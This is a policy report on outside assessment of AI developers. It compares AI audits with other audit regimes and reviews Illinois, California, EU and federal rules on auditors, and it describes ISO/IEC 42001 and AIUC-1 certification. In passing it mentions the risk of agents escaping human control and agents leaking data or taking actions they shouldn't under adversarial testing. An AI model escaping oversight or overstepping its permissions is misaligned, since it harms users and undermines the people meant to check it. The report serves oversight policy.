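| US air accidents | The law gives the job to the NTSB | Taxpayers | Wreckage, records and testimony | The NTSB | Congress; parties can ask the NTSB to reconsider | Recommendations, which the FAA can turn into rules |
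| Payment card breaches | The breached business, from an approved list | The breached business | Systems and logs, under the card networks' rules | The report goes to the card networks and the bank, not the public | The industry's standards council | Charges, repairs and possibly no more card payments |
| Antivirus tests | The tester, though vendors can often refuse | Vendors or buyers of the results | Little beyond a copy of the product | The tester | AMTSO, for tests under its standard | Lost awards and sales |
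| Voluntary AI assessments in 2026 | Usually the developer | The developer, donors or the assessor | Whatever the contract allows | The assessor, often after redactions | No dedicated body | Nothing automatic |

Companies often pick or pay their own assessors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues said that in every other market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. AI differs more in the last two columns of the table. An AI developer with a bad assessment may face only criticism, while a company with a bad audit or a plant with illegal emissions may face a regulator.

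### Where the comparisons break down

AI has fewer settled standards than the other fields. Accountants work from detailed rules, and Gujarat's limit on airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Nobody has an equivalent number for the risk that agents will escape human control. An AI auditor can check whether a company keeps complete logs but has no agreed way to decide whether the company is safe enough. Standards for narrower questions, such as how to report an attack success rate, should be much easier to agree on.

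AI products also change faster. A company's accounts cover a fixed period, and a plant's machinery may stay much the same from one audit to the next. When METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared, it no longer covered the company's newest models. Antivirus testing is a better precedent, because antivirus products update constantly and some laboratories publish new results every two months. But those laboratories repeat largely automated tests, and an assessment that depends on interviews and internal documents takes much longer.

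AI assessors also have very few potential clients. There are only four or five leading developers, so an assessor that loses access to one loses a large part of its market. The four largest accounting firms, by contrast, audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the value of the US stock market, and each could survive losing a client. Duflo and colleagues say that a market with only a few large audit firms can encourage honest work, because each has a reputation to protect. They add that recent American experience shows this isn't enough without oversight. Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms when Enron failed, is the obvious example.

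Strict independence rules would worsen the shortage of qualified assessors. A ban on anyone who has recently worked for a developer would exclude many of the people who understand its systems. In aviation, the NTSB uses the manufacturer's engineers to help establish the facts but keeps them out of the analysis. An AI assessor could involve a developer's researchers in the same way.

Finally, AI assessors may never learn that they were wrong. Auditors can learn that they missed something when a company corrects its accounts, and crash investigators can learn from a second crash that they misunderstood the first. But an AI assessor's judgement that catastrophe is unlikely could be badly mistaken for years without any visible sign. Smaller incidents provide some feedback, which is a good reason to investigate them thoroughly.

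Supporters of outside assessment can reply that other fields also started before they had good standards. In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. According to Koivula and Tlaie, more than 20 business owners then formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. That association was the beginning of TÜV, whose inspectors now check products from cars to medical devices. AMTSO's members tested antivirus products for years before agreeing on a standard. Assessors will have little chance to develop a complete science of risk if AI companies wait for one before letting them in.

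The reply is persuasive, but experience helps only if someone finds the mistakes. An association that insured boilers had to pay when one exploded, so it had good reason to improve its inspections. Gujarat's plants had been filing audits for 13 years when the experiment began, and the readings were still unreliable. AI assessors could avoid that by having a second team repeat a sample of the tests that have clear answers, and by publishing how often the results differ.

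## Licences, registers and certificates for outside assessors

An accountant needs a licence to audit a listed company, but as of December 2026 anyone in the United States can offer to audit an AI developer. New state laws will start to change that in 2028 and 2029. Assessors and AI vendors already advertise several kinds of certificate, and a buyer has to work out what each one proves.

### Five kinds of official status

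Sales material often uses "registered", "licensed", "accredited" and "certified" as if they meant the same thing.

| Status | Who or what has it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The assessor | A public body has the assessor's details on a list, and may be able to strike it off |
| Licence | The assessor | A government has judged the assessor fit for work that nobody may do without permission |
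| Accreditation | The assessor | A recognised body has checked that the assessor is competent at a particular type of assessment |
| Certification of a management system | The AI company | The company had procedures for managing risk, and followed them, when the auditor looked |
| A finding about a system | One version of a model or product | What happened when someone tested it under stated conditions |

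Only an assessor's findings directly describe how an AI system behaves, so if a vendor advertises a test by a registered auditor, the buyer still needs to see the results. Even a licensed assessor might produce an audit at the lowest AI Assurance Level if the client showed it very little.

### Illinois requires audits, and California regulates auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls it the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. From 1 January 2028, every large developer of frontier models must hire an outside auditor once a year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed text that predates the signed version, covers companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations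 to train a model.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Because developers write their own frameworks, a company that sets its danger threshold far too high could still pass the audit if it sticks to that threshold.

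The engrossed bill entitles the auditor to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on site and can restrict note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result of the audit.

The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full version. Illinois officials could therefore be limited to the redacted copy, like readers of METR's redacted November study of Anthropic.

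Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The state can also fine a developer for breaking the developer's own framework, so an honest audit could become evidence against the company that paid for it. This gives developers a reason to look for a lenient auditor, and Illinois neither licenses nor registers auditors.

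In California, by contrast, two laws signed on 9 September 2026 regulate AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. From 1 January 2029, the first bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A bank that hires a firm to attack a chatbot before buying it probably wouldn't need to use a registered firm.

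To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, its certifications and a description of its methods. It doesn't have to pass an exam, and the state must say publicly that registration isn't an endorsement. Registered auditors can't audit their own work, which could rule out a firm in Goodfire's position at OpenAI. Their reports must list anything within the scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in their access, and readers should probably look at that list first.

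California can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register. Because nobody may do this work unregistered, removal would have much the same effect as losing a licence. An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars this only while they are working on the audit.

The second law, SB 813, lets the state designate auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Designation is closer to accreditation than to a licence, because auditors can work without it and developers do not have to use IVOs. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

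An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has no commission, and each applicant proposes its own tests and methods. Two designated IVOs could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model without either breaking a rule.

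### Europe's code and the White House accord

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for outsiders to test the model itself. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign when the code came out, so it had to show compliance in some other way.

The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Before releasing one, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it, with two exceptions. It can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because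 few assessors are available, developers may often qualify for the second exception.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, or 100 times Illinois's largest fine for a single violation.

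In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no court can enforce it. A signatory could legally dismiss its auditor after a bad report, though it would be breaking its promise and might face criticism.

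### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create a true licence for AI assessors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It sorts developers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years.

A developer with more than $50 million in revenue that has spent at least $1 billion would count as "large" and need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework, much as in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent, would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough.

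Under the bill, a model is good enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would save 1,000 lives a year through better medicine but might cause a disaster that kills a million people. The model passes if the yearly chance of disaster is one in 10,000, which is an expected loss of 100 lives a year, but fails if the chance is one in 500, which is an expected loss of 2,000. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell those two cases apart, so two honest IVOs could easily disagree.

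A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs and would have to revoke a licence in certain cases, including when an IVO has lost its independence from the AI industry or when the models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection. In the second case, an IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a strong reason to document the weaknesses they find.

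The FRONTIER Act's fines would be much larger than those in Illinois. A developer that broke the transparency, reporting or compliance audit rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. Democrats then won the House in the midterm elections. *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) names Frank Pallone as the committee's likely new chairman. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was still unclear what shape Congress's work on AI would take.

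The bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If Congress passes it in that form, Illinois's audits may never begin as planned.

| Law or proposal | Who must undergo assessment | Who assesses | Against what | When | Main penalty |
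|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A competent and independent third party | The law's rules on the developer's own framework | Yearly from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors, for covered audits | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | Registration compulsory from 2029 | The auditor's removal from the register |
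| California SB 813 | Nobody | IVOs that the state designates | Methods that each IVO proposes | Criteria due by 2028 | Loss of IVO status |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Qualified independent evaluators | The model's systemic risks | Before release, with exceptions | Fines under the AI Act |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large and very large developers | A third party, plus a licensed IVO for very large ones | The developer's own framework, and whether it is adequate | Yearly compliance audits, starting within a year of enactment | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

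### Would licensed assessors be strict?

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed licensed private regulators for AI in 2019. In their scheme, the government sets the outcome it wants, private firms compete to find the best way of achieving it, and the government can withdraw a firm's licence. The main advocate today is Fathom, a non-profit. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the California law.

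Fathom (2026) argues that AI changes too quickly for legislators to write detailed tests into law. Licensed assessors can keep improving their methods, and the government can remove any whose work proves unreliable. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also prefers licensed assessors to technical standards fixed by statute.

A licence changes an assessor's incentives, because one that wins work by going easy on its clients could lose them all at once. But developers would still hire and pay their IVOs, as Gujarat's factories once hired and paid their auditors. IVOs might compete by being lenient as well as by being good, and the threat of losing a licence works only if the government notices. Suppose a careless IVO lets through models that together carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. After ten years, there would still be about a 90 per cent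 chance that nothing had gone wrong:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

The government would therefore have to inspect the IVOs' work directly, as the PCAOB inspects financial auditors. The FRONTIER Act would let it revoke a licence before any disaster, but officials could use that power well only if they had the skill to spot a bad assessment. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make developers fix weaknesses early, instead of waiting to step in until a catastrophe is imminent.

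A shortage of assessors would further weaken the threat of losing a licence, because officials might hesitate to revoke one if only three firms held them. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by amuse on X, warns that a handful of licensed firms could also become a bottleneck that keeps new developers out. It acknowledges that only very large developers would need an IVO, and that the bill requires a yearly government study of whether there are enough assessors and whether they are independent.

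Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and says third-party audits alone are not enough, amuse on X reports. A government agency wouldn't need to keep clients happy, but it would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and a new administration could change its priorities.

Critics of licensing also worry about capture, in which an industry comes to control the people meant to check it. OpenAI supports compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026), and California's working groups on IVO standards must include engineers from competing AI companies. Neither fact proves capture, since standards written without those engineers might be unworkable and some developers dislike the idea of audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing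 the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the federal legislation. The FRONTIER Act guards against capture mainly by requiring an IVO to report its funding sources and show that it is independent of the industry.

*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) makes a different criticism of the bill, arguing that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen and someone truly independent verifies them.

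The liability objection has already changed one law. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a legal presumption in their favour in civil suits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. A patient who received dangerous advice from a certified model would have had to overcome that presumption in court. This would have given developers a reason to buy the easiest certificate available. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case, so a jury can consider how thorough the audit was.

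### What ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 cover

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. It requires the organisation to have a policy, give named people responsibility, assess risks and effects on the public, control its data and suppliers, and correct its mistakes. Certification firms issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies check the firms. The International Organization for Standardization helps write the standard but doesn't issue certificates. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

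The standard doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or specify which capabilities are too dangerous to release, so two companies can both hold the certificate even if one sells a much riskier product. Each certificate also has a scope, which may cover only some of a company's services.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate. That May, its biological weapons classifiers began failing on contractors' feedback platforms, and the failure lasted eleven months. A customer would have been mistaken to take the certificate as proof that the safeguards were running everywhere. The auditors weren't necessarily wrong, because a company can have sound procedures and still make a serious mistake, and the platforms may have been outside the certificate's scope.

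AIUC-1, which the AI Underwriting Company launched in 2025, is closer to a product test. It applies to AI agents and covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An approved audit firm checks the applicant's policies and controls, and testers attack the agent to see whether it leaks data, invents facts or takes actions it shouldn't. The certificate lasts a year, and the company has to repeat the technical tests at least every three months.

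The tests also help an insurer set a price. Suppose an agent handles a million customer conversations a year and makes a costly mistake in one of every 100,000, with an average loss of $20,000. The insurer should expect ten claims a year, worth $200,000. If testing leads the vendor to halve the error rate, the insurer can charge about $100,000 less. Unlike an ordinary certifier, an insurer that accepts a sloppy test will lose money on claims, so it has a reason to be strict. In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced insurance for its agents based on AIUC-1 certification.

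That incentive depends on who pays the claims. A company that arranges policies for a fee, while another insurer bears the losses, has less reason to insist on hard tests. Every policy also has a limit. If the limit is $5 million, the insurer pays no more for a $1 billion disaster than for a $5 million one. The premium therefore reflects common, fairly small losses and is a poor measure of catastrophic risk. An AIUC-1 certificate applies to an agent with particular tools and settings, so it doesn't show that the underlying model is safe in other products.

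### A dispute over security certificates

A certificate is also reliable only if someone has done the checks. In March 2026, TechCrunch reported an anonymous writer's accusations against Delve, an American company whose software helps businesses obtain general security and privacy certificates. The writer claimed that Delve had produced auditors' conclusions before any auditor reviewed the evidence, and had supplied records of board meetings and tests that never took place.

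Delve denied misleading its customers. It said that it automates the preparation of evidence but doesn't issue reports, and that these come only from independent, licensed auditors. It also said that customers can choose their own auditor and that, like its competitors, it gives them templates for documenting their procedures.

The two accounts differ on who did the auditor's work, and a buyer can't tell from a logo on the vendor's website. A buyer can ask for the full report, find out which firm signed it and check the firm's status with the body that licensed or accredited it. The buyer can also ask the vendor for a few original records behind the report, such as the results of a security test, and check that they describe the vendor's own systems.
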